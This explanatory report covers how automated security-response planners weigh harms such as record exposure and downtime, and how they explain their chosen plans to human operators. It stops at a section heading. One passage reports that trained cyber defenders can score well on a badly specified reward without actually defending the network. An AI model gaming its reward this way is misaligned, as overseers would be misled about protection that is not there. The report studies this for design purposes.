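# How automated security systems explain their mitigation plans

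## How automated security systems respond to attacks, and where the operator comes in

An automated security response system is software that acts against attacks on a computer network, whereas a detection system only raises an alarm. It may isolate a server, block traffic from certain addresses, or force every user to log in again. A mitigation plan is the set of actions the system proposes or carries out to limit an attack. Nearly every plan damages something the organisation wants to keep. For example, isolating a server stops it from leaking more records but also prevents it from serving customers. Some systems therefore compare possible plans and choose the one that best balances data loss, downtime and other harms.

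A human operator supervises the system and can approve, change or stop its plan. To do that well, the operator needs to know why the system chose the plan. The system itself is the obvious source of an explanation because it holds the figures behind the choice. Research on generating these explanations draws on computer security, robotics and automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing courses of action. Much of the method comes from a group at Carnegie Mellon University that was building self-adjusting software long before it tried to explain that software's choices.

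### One response from start to finish

Engineers usually picture a self-adjusting system as a loop of four stages: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Rainbow, a framework from Carnegie Mellon (Garlan, Cheng and colleagues, 2004), adds this loop to an existing system from the outside, so nobody has to rewrite the system. Probes take measurements from the running system, and gauges turn them into properties of a model. The model is a graph of the system's clients, servers and databases and the connections between them, with figures such as load and bandwidth attached. An evaluator periodically checks the model against constraints, such as a maximum response time. When the system breaks a constraint, an adaptation engine chooses a change and effectors make it.

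The 2004 case studies covered a web service with slow responses and a videoconference, and neither involved an attacker. In *Architecture-Based Self-Protection*, Schmerl, Cámara and colleagues (2014) applied Rainbow to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers send a site so many requests, or requests that take so much computing to answer, that ordinary visitors cannot get through. Their test site, Znn, imitated a news website with a pool of servers behind a load balancer.

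Rainbow tracked four quantities for Znn: the response time for legitimate clients, the number of active servers (which cost money), the percentage of clients that were malicious, and "annoyance", the disruption caused by the countermeasures. Engineers had written three strategies in advance. One absorbs the attack by switching on spare servers and serving plainer pages. Another tries to eliminate it by dropping requests from blacklisted clients and limiting the rate of the rest. The third asks visitors to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, and to log in again.

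At the planning stage, Rainbow predicts the effects of each strategy. In the presentation's worked example, legitimate clients wait 1,500 milliseconds, 90 per cent of clients are malicious, two servers are running and annoyance is zero. Rainbow expects the candidate strategy to change these figures to 1,250 milliseconds, 10 per cent, 2.25 servers and an annoyance of 50. (The presentation omits the minus sign from the 80-point fall in malicious clients, but the sum requires it.) Rainbow then combines the four predictions into one score, using weights that people have set, and runs the strategy with the best score. Effectors carry it out by rewriting configuration files and restarting the web servers on the load balancer. Each strategy is a small decision tree in which Rainbow takes a step, waits for the effect to settle, measures again and uses the result to choose the next step.

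In a small test, Schmerl and colleagues ran everything on one host machine, with one ordinary client sending one request per second and two malicious clients sending twenty each. The attack began after fifteen seconds. Without Rainbow, the response time rose from around 2 seconds to over 10 and stayed there; with Rainbow, it returned to around 2. They note that the test does not accurately simulate a real attack, and the result is best read as evidence that the loop works and picks different strategies under different priorities.

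### Planners, Markov decision processes and policies

In that experiment, Rainbow scored three strategies that people had written. A planner searches through possible courses of action, including combinations that nobody wrote down, for the one that scores best.

To search, a planner needs a model of what its actions might lead to. The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, the probability of every outcome of an action, and the costs. Suppose an attacker controls one office workstation and wants to get into the customer database. The system can take the database offline until a technician has cleaned the workstation, which means six hours of lost work but is certain to end the attack. Or it can block the workstation's traffic, which means one hour of lost work and ends the attack seven times in ten. The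 other three times, the attacker finds another route to the database, and the only remaining option is to shut the database down and restore it, which means ten hours of lost work.

The planner works backwards from the end. Blocking costs one hour for certain plus a three-in-ten chance of ten more, so four hours on average, and that beats six. If the attacker were more skilled and found another route six times in ten, blocking would cost seven hours on average and the planner would take the database offline at once. The general rule is

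$$J(s) = \min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, J(s') \Big],$$

where $J(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ onwards, $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$, and the sum averages the cost still to come over the states $s'$ that might follow.

The output is a policy. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a plan in the strict sense as a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, and a policy as a rule that gives the action to take in every state. In the invented case, the policy is to block while the attacker holds only the workstation, and to shut down and restore once the attacker reaches the database. "Mitigation plan" covers both forms because the operator sees a proposed response either way.

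A two-line policy is easy to check, but a model of a real network may have far too many states to check by hand. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #10*, a summary of the Carnegie Mellon work on a research portal, also calls manual inspection of an MDP policy infeasible because the policy and its costs lack the concepts that users care about. Even the invented case has this problem. Its total is "four hours", which doesn't show an operator that one hour is certain and the other three are the risk of losing the database.

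### In the loop and on the loop

An operator *in the loop* must approve a plan before the system carries it out, while an operator *on the loop* watches the system act and may step in. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos makes this distinction in PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*. He says that some decisions need direct approval, others can run under supervision, and a person should be able to interrupt or redirect any response that might affect essential systems. Usage varies, however. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37*, a later summary of the Carnegie Mellon project, places the operator "in the loop" but describes supervision with the power to override, which is "on the loop" as defined here.

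Operators in the two roles need explanations at different times. An operator who must approve an action reads the explanation while the attack continues, so every minute of reading delays the response. An operator on the loop may read it after the server is already offline, and must then decide whether to reverse the action.

There is a respectable case for leaving the operator out. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* observes that people often fail in their security roles, and advises designers to keep them out of the loop where they can and support them properly where they cannot. Speed is another reason. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026), the incident responder Matt Bromiley described an intruder who went from exploring a network to moving between its machines within minutes. But the same article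 also gives the reason most organisations keep a person in the loop: in a 2026 survey of 536 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year.

It is hard to tell how far organisations have automated response, as opposed to detection, partly because vendors run many of the surveys. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79 per cent of respondents from security operations centres use AI or machine-learning tools and that 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow, but these figures cover AI used for any purpose. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* puts the adoption of automated incident response at 39 per cent. The start-up Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders about AI agents for the second half of 2026. According to Infosecurity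 Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 30 per cent of teams let their agents act with high or full autonomy, 23 per cent let them act within set boundaries, and 47 per cent have people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. In an undated survey by another vendor, Darktrace, only 14 per cent allowed independent action and 70 per cent required approval.

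The gap between 30 and 14 per cent is probably due partly to differences in wording and in who answered. In both surveys, the most common arrangement is for a person to carry out or approve the response. The figures show that operators often have to judge a machine's proposed response, but not how many of those machines plan in the way described above, because they don't distinguish planners that weigh alternatives from scripts that run a fixed response or agents built on language models.

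### Explaining a response, and the Carnegie Mellon project

Explaining why traffic is suspicious is different from explaining why a server should be isolated, and most work on explainable AI helps with the first task. An alert is a classification, so the system can explain it by pointing to evidence, such as an odd destination or a login at three in the morning. To explain a response, which is a choice between actions, the system also has to describe what each action would lead to and how heavily it weighs each consequence. An operator can fully accept the explanation of an alert and still think that isolating the payroll server on the last day of the month is a mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues note that DARPA, the American defence research agency, first aimed its influential programme on explainable AI at tasks like classification, and that decisions about sequences of actions add further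 difficulties, including constraints too complex for a person to reason through unaided. The rest of this report deals with explaining responses.

The Carnegie Mellon group studied cooperation between people and automated security systems in a project sponsored by the US National Security Agency. Garlan's *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* lists the project's three aims, which were to work out when and how systems and people should cooperate, to improve people's understanding of automated behaviour and their trust in it through self-explanation, and to let people correct the behaviour when it is wrong. In self-explanation, the system explains its own behaviour using the model it planned with. The work was intended for defence against advanced persistent threats, which are long, patient intrusions by capable attackers.

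The project depends on making the planner's priorities explicit in its model. Garlan argues that the system can then give a rational account of the principles that led to a plan, and that a user can correct those priorities without knowing the mathematics. For example, a planner that chooses between options by computing their expected downtime can also report those figures to the operator. Only studies with operators can show whether they understand the report or make better decisions with it.

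In a talk to the project's sponsors and fellow researchers, Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, listed six questions that an explanation should answer. Put in the third person, they are:

1. What is the system trying to achieve? (Its goal, the quantities it optimises, the limits it must respect.)
2. What did it decide to do?
3. What results does it expect from that plan?
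4. What were the reasonable alternatives?
5. Why did it reject them?
6. What would change if its priorities were different?

In the 2014 news-site experiment, the planning system Rainbow already had much of the information needed for an explanation: a goal, four measured quantities, a chosen strategy with its predicted state, and two rejected strategies with their lower scores. Answering the sixth question would mean changing the weights and running the selection again, which Schmerl and colleagues did when they tested the system under three sets of priorities. They used all this information to choose strategies and check the choices. Work on turning it into sentences for an operator came later, mostly outside security. The sample explanation in Garlan's talk is about a robot choosing between two corridors, and a colleague's part of the same talk lists cybersecurity under future work.

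### Explainable security

*Explainable Security* (Viganò and Magazzeni, 2018) had already proposed a wider research programme of that name, modelled on DARPA's explainable AI programme and organised by six questions: who explains to whom, what, where, when, why and how. The paper is a roadmap and contains no experiments. It lists designers, users, analysts, defenders and attackers as people who give or need explanations, at different levels of detail. In this scheme, the operator of a response system is a defender who needs an explanation at run time. One of the paper's examples is similar, a supervisor at a critical plant who has to judge the impact of an ongoing attack and decide on countermeasures.

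Viganò and Magazzeni also adopt a distinction between confidence and trust from Pieters's *Explanation and Trust* (2010), which draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. For Pieters, confidence means feeling safe with a system without knowing its risks or considering alternatives, as most people do with the electricity supply. Trust means choosing to rely on a system after considering its risks and the alternatives. An explanation meant to give confidence therefore reassures people without showing how the system works, while one meant to support trust shows how it works, including its risks. Pieters's own cases were expert systems and electronic voting. His use of "trust" is narrower than the ordinary one, which covers any favourable attitude towards a system.

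Pieters's distinction between explanations for confidence and explanations for trust fits mitigation plans well. "The server is offline as a precaution and your data is safe" is an explanation for confidence, and may be all that a customer needs. An operator who has to approve the plan is choosing between alternatives and needs an explanation for trust. Answers to the fourth and fifth of Garlan's questions would provide what Pieters says trust requires. Pieters also notes that in AI the system usually explains itself, while in information security the designers do the explaining. A planner that explains its own mitigation plan applies the AI practice to security.

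Detailed explanations are riskier in a security system than in a planner or a database, where more detail normally helps explain why an action is impossible or a query was refused. Viganò and Magazzeni warn that a security system's explanation may reveal something sensitive. For example, a login page that reports a wrong password confirms that the user exists. They propose withholding some details, but concede that an incomplete explanation may not explain enough. A good answer to Garlan's six questions would show an intruder with access to the operator's screen which countermeasures the defender considered, which it rejected, and what it gives the highest priority to protecting.

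## The values a security planner acts on

Rainbow could give each strategy in the news-site experiment a single score because people had decided beforehand how much each of four quantities should count. Schmerl and colleagues used these weights to account for the business context of an attack, which they had criticized other self-protecting software for ignoring. A planner's value system consists of its quality attributes, their weights and the limits its plans may not cross. A quality attribute is something the plans should keep low or high, such as downtime or the number of records exposed.

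### One intruder, four plans

This case and all its figures are invented. An intruder has taken over a web server that can read a customer database. The planner can choose from four plans and predicts three harms for each: customer records exposed, minutes of downtime and hours of analysts' work. The organisation set the weights at 3 points for every thousand records, 1 for every minute and 5 for every analyst hour.

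| Plan | Records exposed (thousands) | Downtime (minutes) | Analyst hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: isolate the server now | 2 | 60 | 1 | 71 |
| B: block the intruder's traffic and patch | 10 | 10 | 3 | 55 |
| C: keep watching the intruder | 30 | 0 | 6 | 120 |
| D: shut the server down partially | 8 | 45 | 3 | 84 |

Plan B scores 3 × 10 + 1 × 10 + 5 × 3 = 55 points, the lowest total, so the planner chooses it. Under these weights, a thousand exposed records are as bad as three minutes of downtime, and an hour of an analyst's time is as bad as five minutes of downtime.

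### The cost function

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, give the general form of this sum for a planner that uses a Markov decision process. They worked with a robot finding its way through a building, but nothing in the formula is specific to robots:

$$C(s,a) = \sum_i k_i \, QA_i(s,a), \qquad k_i > 0.$$

$s$ is the current state (say, "intruder on the web server, database untouched") and $a$ is an action the system could take. $QA_i(s,a)$ is the expected amount of attribute $i$ from that one action in that state, and it is never negative. The weight $k_i$ converts that amount into points. The planner chooses actions to keep the total, $C(s,a)$, low. An attribute that people want to keep high must therefore be replaced by its opposite, so availability is measured as downtime.

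The formula covers a single step. For a whole policy $\pi$, which takes action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$, the planner totals each attribute over the steps to come, just as it does with cost:

$$J_i^\pi(s) = QA_i(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, J_i^\pi(s').$$

The entries in the table are totals of this kind. Plan B's 10 thousand records are an average over all the ways the plan could turn out, including a patch that fails. (A system that guards a network indefinitely has no final total, and for that case Sukkerd and colleagues use the long-run average per step.)

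Because the cost is a weighted sum, a whole plan's cost is the same weighted sum of its attribute totals. The system can therefore split B's 55 points exactly into 30 for records, 10 for downtime and 15 for analysts' time. Much of the method for explaining plans relies on this property.

Security researchers use similar sums, though they often write them as rewards, where higher is better. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses only three numbers: a reward for stopping an intrusion, a penalty for acting when there is none, and a penalty for every step an intrusion lasts. The attacker's reward is the exact opposite of the defender's, so the attacker gains whenever the defender shuts something down needlessly. This assumption fits an attacker who wants to cause disruption better than one who wants to steal.

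*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a formula with four terms: the attacker's progress, useful defensive results such as luring the attacker into a decoy, the cost of acting, and needless disruption. The paper mentions that the printed formula leaves out a scale factor, which the software applies when the defender acts outside the attacker's part of the network. The omission makes the formula easier to read, but an explanation has to be built from the function the software runs, because one built from the printed version would get some of the totals wrong.

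### Counts, measurements and invented scales

Sukkerd and colleagues sort quality attributes by how people quantify them, because that determines how a system can report them. Some attributes are counts of events, such as records exposed or machines infected. The system reports these as an expected number, which may be a fraction. For example, 0.2 expected infections could mean a one-in-five chance of a single infection. Other attributes are measured in standard units, such as minutes of downtime.

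Some harms have no accepted unit, so engineers make up a scale. The robot study used intrusiveness, which depended on whether the robot drove through public, semi-private or private areas. Rainbow's "annoyance" is a security example. One strategy had an expected annoyance of 50, which is hard to interpret without a unit. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* likewise scores each attacker success by severity, which rises along the kill chain, the sequence of stages from first reconnaissance to final damage.

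Suppose engineers score a network scan at 1, a stolen password at 3 and a wiped server at 10. A plan with an expected total of 10 might allow ten scans or one wiped server, and an operator who sees only the total cannot tell which. Sukkerd and colleagues argue that such a sum has no well-defined meaning, and propose reporting how often each level of severity is likely to occur, such as "six scans, one stolen password, no wiped servers". This is much better for the operator, but the planner still adds up the scores when it chooses, so anyone checking the choice needs to know that a wiped server counted as ten scans.

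### Limits

A weight sets how much a harm counts against a plan, while a limit rules out every plan that exceeds it, however well the plan does otherwise. Wohlrab and Garlan (2021) point out in *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* that nobody can trade a criterion set by law against other preferences. In the invented case, a limit of 5,000 records leaves only plan A, although A scores 71 and B scores 55, where lower is better. A limit of 30 minutes' downtime leaves B and C. No plan meets both limits, so somebody has to relax one of them while the intruder is still on the server.

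A limit on an expected value can still allow a small chance of a very large loss. A 1% chance of losing 400,000 records has an expected value of 4,000 records lost, which is within a limit of 5,000. An organisation that wants to rule out the large loss has to limit its probability instead.

Some designers use a huge weight where others would set a limit. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for training automated defenders, deducts 10,000 points when an attacker physically destroys an industrial controller. This penalty outweighs almost everything else, but a defender can still trade the risk of destruction against other gains. A defender that maximises expected points would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of destruction to gain anything more than one point elsewhere.

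### Where the weights come from

In research simulators for automated defence, whoever wrote the simulator usually sets the weights. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the weights for CAGE 2, a public challenge for automated defenders. Each turn, the defender loses 0.1 points for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server and 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. It also loses 1 point whenever it restores a machine. Restoring a user machine therefore carries the same penalty as leaving it breached for ten turns, if we ignore the risk that the intrusion spreads.

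The penalty for restoring a machine is also the same for an office computer and the operational server. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns against accidentally giving equal values to different actions, such as restoring a user's machine and restoring an operational server, and recommends that designers justify and document the values they choose.

Working out what a set of weights implies is a good way to check it. In its ransomware scenario, *NetForge RL* gives the defender 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and deducts 2 for isolating a clean one. If $p$ is the probability that the machine is compromised, and we ignore any penalty for the action itself and its later effects, isolating the machine raises the expected score when $5p > 2(1-p)$. The defender should therefore isolate any machine for which $p$ is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.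 An operator can judge this threshold more easily than the two point values.

Rewards in these simulators also help a defender learn. *Less is more?* (2025) found that reward design changes how well the trained defender performs, and that a sparse positive reward often worked better than a dense one made up of many small signals. Designers may therefore adjust the numbers for reasons unrelated to what an organisation cares about. The penalty for restoring a machine is 1 point in the simulator Yawning Titan, and 0.5 and 0 in two simplified schemes that *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) derived from simulators of this kind. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) uses a language model to help design the rewards. Two of its schemes, both labelled "proactive", heavily penalise a defender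 for doing nothing, even when waiting does no harm.

#### Asking people to compare

Wohlrab and Garlan start with the people who have a stake in the system, such as its users and the business that owns it. They observe that most work on self-adjusting software has engineers define the weights by hand and offers them little help. Their method uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which each person compares the attributes two at a time. "Equally preferred" counts as 1, "moderately" as 3, "strongly" as 5, "very strongly" as 7 and "extremely" as 9.

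In their robot example, someone very strongly prefers safety to speed, extremely prefers safety to saving energy, and is indifferent between speed and energy. The answers form a matrix in which each entry is the row's importance relative to the column's:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 7 & 9 \\ 1/7 & 1 & 1 \\ 1/9 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M w = \lambda_{\max} w.$$

Scaling the solution $w$ so that its entries add up to 1 gives the weights, about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The answers are slightly inconsistent, since someone who is indifferent between speed and energy should prefer safety to both by the same amount. To measure the inconsistency, the method takes the amount by which $\lambda_{\max}$, here about 3.01, exceeds the number of attributes and divides it by the value typical of random answers. The ratio here is 0.01, and a ratio up to 0.10 is acceptable.

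In the invented case, the method comes close to the weights in use, as long as every question names an amount. Suppose the organisation judges a thousand exposed records to be 3 times as bad as a minute of downtime, and an analyst hour to be 5 times as bad as a minute of downtime and twice as bad as a thousand exposed records. The resulting weights for a thousand records, a minute of downtime and an analyst hour are in the ratio 2.8 to 1 to 5.3.

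People more often answer in general terms ("safety matters much more than speed"), and applying weights from such answers to raw figures is dangerous because the best plan can then depend on the units. With weights of 0.8 for records, 0.1 for downtime and 0.1 for analyst hours, plan A is best if the planner measures downtime in minutes, but plan C is best if it measures downtime in seconds. Wohlrab and Garlan's example formula, which multiplies collisions, time steps and watt-hours by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, has the same problem, although they add that each attribute will need a curve showing which values are good enough and which are insufficient.

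*Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2023) handles the different units by first putting every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, where the worst value among the possible plans scores 0. On this scale, the invented weights of 3 for records, 1 for downtime and 5 for analyst hours become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Analyst time has the largest raw weight but the least influence, because the plans differ by only five hours. An operator who sees "analyst hours: 5" at the top of a list of weights will probably overestimate how much analyst time affects the choice of plan.

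However, rescaling makes the effect of the weights depend on the worst plan in the set. Suppose someone adds a plan that nobody would choose because it exposes 300 thousand records. If the weights stay the same, each record then counts for a tenth of what it did before, and Plan C rises from last place to second.

#### Reaching agreement

A security team, an operations team and a finance department will give different answers. Wohlrab and Garlan measure the disagreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance,

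$$W = \frac{12 S}{m^2 (n^3 - n)},$$

where $m$ people rank $n$ attributes and $S$ is the sum of squared differences between each attribute's total rank and the average total. It runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Suppose the security team ranks records first, downtime second and analyst hours third, operations swaps the first two, and finance puts analyst hours first, records second and downtime third. The totals are 5, 6 and 7, so $S = 2$ and $W$ is about 0.11, well below the 0.3 that the later tool accepts as moderate agreement. The coefficient uses only rankings, so it misses a dispute between two people who both put records first but would pay very different amounts to protect them.

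When agreement is too low, the participants exchange reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. They then average their weights, and the organisation can choose to count some people's more heavily than others'. Wohlrab and Garlan acknowledge that a participant may exaggerate a preference to cancel out someone else's.

They later built a tool for the process, with sliders for the comparisons, a form for limits and a chat window. SoS-VO reports that they tried it in a think-aloud study, in which 14 university staff and doctoral students said what they were thinking as they worked. Each participant played an end user who needed a robot to move at 2 metres per second or faster, while the researcher played a safety expert who allowed at most 1. Most participants began to negotiate. Some overruled the expert because the tool gave end users the highest authority over speed, and others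 gave way because they assumed the expert had good reasons.

Participants read the bar charts of preferences easily but found it hard to tell whether several people's preferences agreed, and they valued the tool's suggestions for resolving conflicts. About two in five said the tool was not easy to use. One faculty member wondered how the individual preferences turned into the final weights, and an operator might well wonder the same. The study is useful evidence on whether people can follow such a process, but not on whether the resulting weights are good, since the participants were playing roles and the outcome did not affect them. SoS-VO suggests using the approach to combine security requirements with other requirements, but the study did not test that.

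### Goals, security policies and moral values

Garlan lists a planner's goal separately from its objectives and constraints. A goal is a condition that a plan either achieves or doesn't, such as "the intruder no longer controls the web server". Several plans may achieve the same goal, and the planner uses its value system to rank them.

A security policy is an organisation's set of rules about what people and systems may do, for example that only two named administrators may read the payment table. (It is unrelated to a policy in the planner's sense.) Some of these rules belong in the value system as limits. But a security policy normally doesn't specify how much downtime is worth accepting to protect another thousand records, and a planner needs a number for that.

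A value system specifies trade-offs, not moral values. A weight of 3 on exposed records, for example, determines how the planner trades exposed records against downtime. It doesn't account for what the organisation owes the customers whose records it holds, and those customers probably had no part in choosing the weight. A planner can follow its weights perfectly and still produce a plan that many people would consider wrong.

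### Optimal but misaligned

A misaligned plan is best by the system's weights but not by the operator's. Suppose the web server belongs to a hospital, and the operator thinks the penalty for exposing a thousand patient records should be 10 points instead of 3. By the operator's weights, A has a total penalty of 85 points and B has 125. The planner still chooses B because it uses the system's weights, even though all its predictions are correct and its search has no fault.

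Misalignment differs from an error in the model. If the patch in plan B takes two hours longer than the planner predicted, B may be a bad plan even for an operator who agrees with every weight, and the remedy is a better estimate. But a missing attribute does cause misalignment, because leaving it out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. For example, patching a server may destroy traces that investigators need, and none of the three attributes in the table measures that loss.

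Sukkerd and colleagues, who tested whether people could recognise misaligned plans, regard some misalignment as inevitable because preferences change with time and circumstances and methods for learning them are imperfect. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* describes a related failure in trained defenders, which can score well on a badly specified reward without defending the network. But the definition of misalignment depends on the operator, who can be wrong. An operator who cares only about keeping the site online will find plan A misaligned even where the law requires it.

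### Whether harms can be added at fixed rates

The weighted sum assumes that a given amount of one harm always makes up for a given amount of another. Wohlrab and Garlan state this assumption and adopt it because the method is simple and widely used. The assumption is often a fair approximation when plans differ only slightly, but it fails in several ways that matter during an attack.

At 1 point a minute, the sixtieth minute of downtime counts as much as the first. In reality, a customer may reload the page after one minute and go to a competitor after ten. The curves that Wohlrab and Garlan propose would capture this, but the planner would have to track past downtime as part of the state, because the harm of the next minute would depend on how long the site had already been down. The system could also no longer explain the harm of downtime as a fixed number of points per minute.

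The right rate may also change as the attack develops. *DeepStage* (2026), which trains defenders against long, multi-stage intrusions, scores an action in stage $k$ as

$$R = \alpha_k R_{\text{security}} - \beta_k \lambda C,$$

where $R_{\text{security}}$ measures how well the action blocks or contains the attacker, $C$ is its operational cost and $\lambda$ sets the general price of disruption. In later stages, such as when the attacker is copying data out, $\alpha_k$ typically rises and $\beta_k$ falls, so the defender accepts more disruption. This is sensible, but an operator who learns the exchange rate early in an attack will misjudge later decisions unless the system reports the change. Engineers can also keep the weights fixed by treating downtime before the copying starts and downtime during it as two separate attributes.

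Another weakness is that no set of positive weights will make the planner choose plan D, even though an organisation could reasonably want it, since no other plan in the table is at least as good on all three harms. Mixing a quarter of A's figures with three quarters of B's gives 8 thousand records, 22.5 minutes and 2.5 hours. This mixture equals D on records and is lower on the other two harms, so its weighted total harm is lower than D's under any positive weights. That total lies between those of A and B, so at least one of those plans must also have a lower total than D.

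Suppose the organisation has to notify a regulator if more than 9,000 records leak, and breaks a contract if the site is down for more than 50 minutes. D is then the only plan that avoids both. An operator cannot get D by adjusting the weights, but can get it by entering the two thresholds as limits.

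## Explaining a plan by its consequences and the alternatives it rejected

A system can also use limits to explain its choice. In a method from Carnegie Mellon, the system chooses a plan, then runs the planner again with one harm, such as the number of exposed records, limited to less than the first plan would cause. It describes the new plan to the operator, including what would be better and worse than under the first. This is a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason for choosing one plan over a particular alternative.

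In *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2018) introduced a way to describe a planning problem that keeps the information an explanation needs, and an algorithm that justifies the planner's choice in terms of its objectives. In a 2020 paper, they specified how to compute the alternatives and tested the explanations on people. Both papers demonstrated the method on a mobile robot crossing a building, so applying it to plans A to D is only an invented example of how it might work in security.

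### A model that keeps the meaning of each cost

A planner needs only one number for the total harm of each action in each state. But if engineers added up the harms themselves and entered only the total, nobody could tell from the planner's output how many records a plan would expose or how much downtime it would cause. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore ask the designer to enter each kind of harm separately.

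The model's states and actions include the details that affect each harm, such as the type of area a location is in, or the length of a movement and the density of obstacles along it. A separate function for each quality attribute calculates the expected amount from these details: travel time from distance, collisions from obstacles, and intrusiveness from the type of area. The designer also supplies an everyday term for each attribute. A security version might record how many customer records each server can read and how long each isolation lasts. A team whose planner already uses a single blended score would have to split that score into separate attributes before using the method.

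Once the planner has chosen a policy, the system computes the expected total of each attribute and puts it into a fixed phrase, such as "the expected number of collisions is 0.8". It can also report how many points each total adds to the plan's cost, such as the 30, 10 and 15 that make up plan B's 55. In his January 2019 project report, Garlan describes using both the totals and their costs when comparing the plan with others.

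### Searching for an alternative

In the invented case, the operator could read the other three plans from a table. A real planner returns one policy without listing the runners-up, and even a problem with only 20 states and three actions in each has about 3.5 billion possible policies. Most of them are also useless for an explanation, because almost any plan looks good compared with a bad enough alternative.

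Sukkerd and colleagues compare the chosen plan only with Pareto-optimal alternatives. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is at least as good on every quality attribute and better on at least one. Each comparison therefore shows a real trade-off, because switching to the alternative would improve one attribute and worsen another.

The search takes one attribute at a time. To look for a plan that improves on attribute $i$, the system replaces the planner's cost function with

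$$C^{(i)}(s,a) = k_i'\,QA_i(s,a) + \sum_{j \neq i} k_j\,QA_j(s,a), \qquad J_i^\pi(s_0) \le \theta_i.$$

The weight $k_i'$ is small, and $\theta_i$ is a threshold below the chosen plan's own expected amount of $i$, counted from the starting state $s_0$. The other weights stay as they were. (The paper also rescales the attributes so that their sizes are comparable, which the example can do without.)

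Suppose the system looks for a plan that exposes fewer records than B's 10 thousand. With a threshold of 5 thousand, only plan A qualifies, so the search returns A. With a threshold of 8 thousand, both A and D qualify. If the weight on exposure falls from 3 to 0.1, A's total is 0.2 + 60 + 5 = 65.2 points and D's is 0.8 + 45 + 15 = 60.8, so the search returns D, which has the lower total.

If exposure kept its full weight of 3, A would win by 71 points to 84, because plans would keep scoring better as exposure fell far below the threshold. With a small weight, the planner picks the plan that meets the threshold with the least damage to everything else. In this example, D wins whenever the weight is below about 0.83. But a weight of zero would be too low, because two plans that differed only in exposure would score the same, and the planner might return the worse one.

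If all the weights are positive, the resulting plan is Pareto-optimal. If another plan were better on one attribute and no worse on the others, that plan would also meet the threshold and have a lower cost, so the search would have returned it instead.

The threshold lets the search find plans like D that no set of weights selects. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a small example from outside security, with two rewards to maximise. One action earns 1 and 0, another earns 0.5 and 0.5, and a third earns 0.65 and 0.3. None of them is better than another on both rewards, but under any weighting the third scores lower than one of the other two. Requiring at least 0.6 of the first reward and then maximising the second would select the third action. (The example's closing line names a different action by mistake, since that action is worse on both rewards.)

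The search still uses the planner's weights for the other harms. If an analyst hour counted as 10 points instead of 5, B would remain the best plan, but the search with a threshold of 8 thousand would return A instead of D. An operator who disagrees with the weight on analysts' time may therefore be shown an alternative that is less relevant to them.

### The explanation for plan B

To turn the comparison into sentences, the system fills in a template written in the first person. The template has places for the improvements, the alternative plan and the deteriorations, and it ends by restating the improvements and deteriorations without figures. For plan B, with A as the alternative, the operator would read:

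> I plan to block the intruder's traffic and patch the server. I expect this to expose 10,000 records, cause 10 minutes of downtime and take 3 hours of analysts' work. Isolating the server now instead would reduce the exposed records to 2,000 and the analysts' work to 1 hour, but increase the downtime to 60 minutes. I decided against it because those reductions are not worth the extra downtime.

The robot's explanations have the same form. In a sample from Garlan's talk, the robot plans a route that takes 5 minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions and some intrusion. Another route would take 4 minutes, but with 0.4 expected collisions and much more intrusion. The robot rejects it because saving a minute isn't worth the added collisions and intrusion.

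The words "not worth" summarize the planner's arithmetic. Compared with plan B, plan A saves 24 points on records and 10 on analysts' work but adds 50 on downtime, so it is 16 points worse overall. The template omits these points, but an operator can still judge the trade-off from the amounts, by asking whether protecting 8,000 records and saving two hours of work justifies 50 minutes of downtime. The hospital operator, who gives exposed records more weight, would probably decide that it does and ask for plan A. Judging the trade-off this way does not show whether "not worth it" is the true reason for the choice.

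The system repeats the search for the other attributes. When it looks for a plan with less downtime, it finds plan C, which would save 10 minutes but expose another 20,000 records and take three more hours of analysts' work. When it looks for a plan with less analyst work, it finds plan A again. One comparison with A is enough for both searches that found it, since the template lists everything that A improves.

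A comparison of two plans can leave out any attribute they share. Plans B and D both need three analyst hours, so comparing them requires mentioning only records and downtime. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) applies this principle to a robot that describes how two plans differ. Its algorithm produced explanations that would take the robot less time to communicate than a baseline's. The paper leaves a user study for future work.

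#### When nothing conflicts

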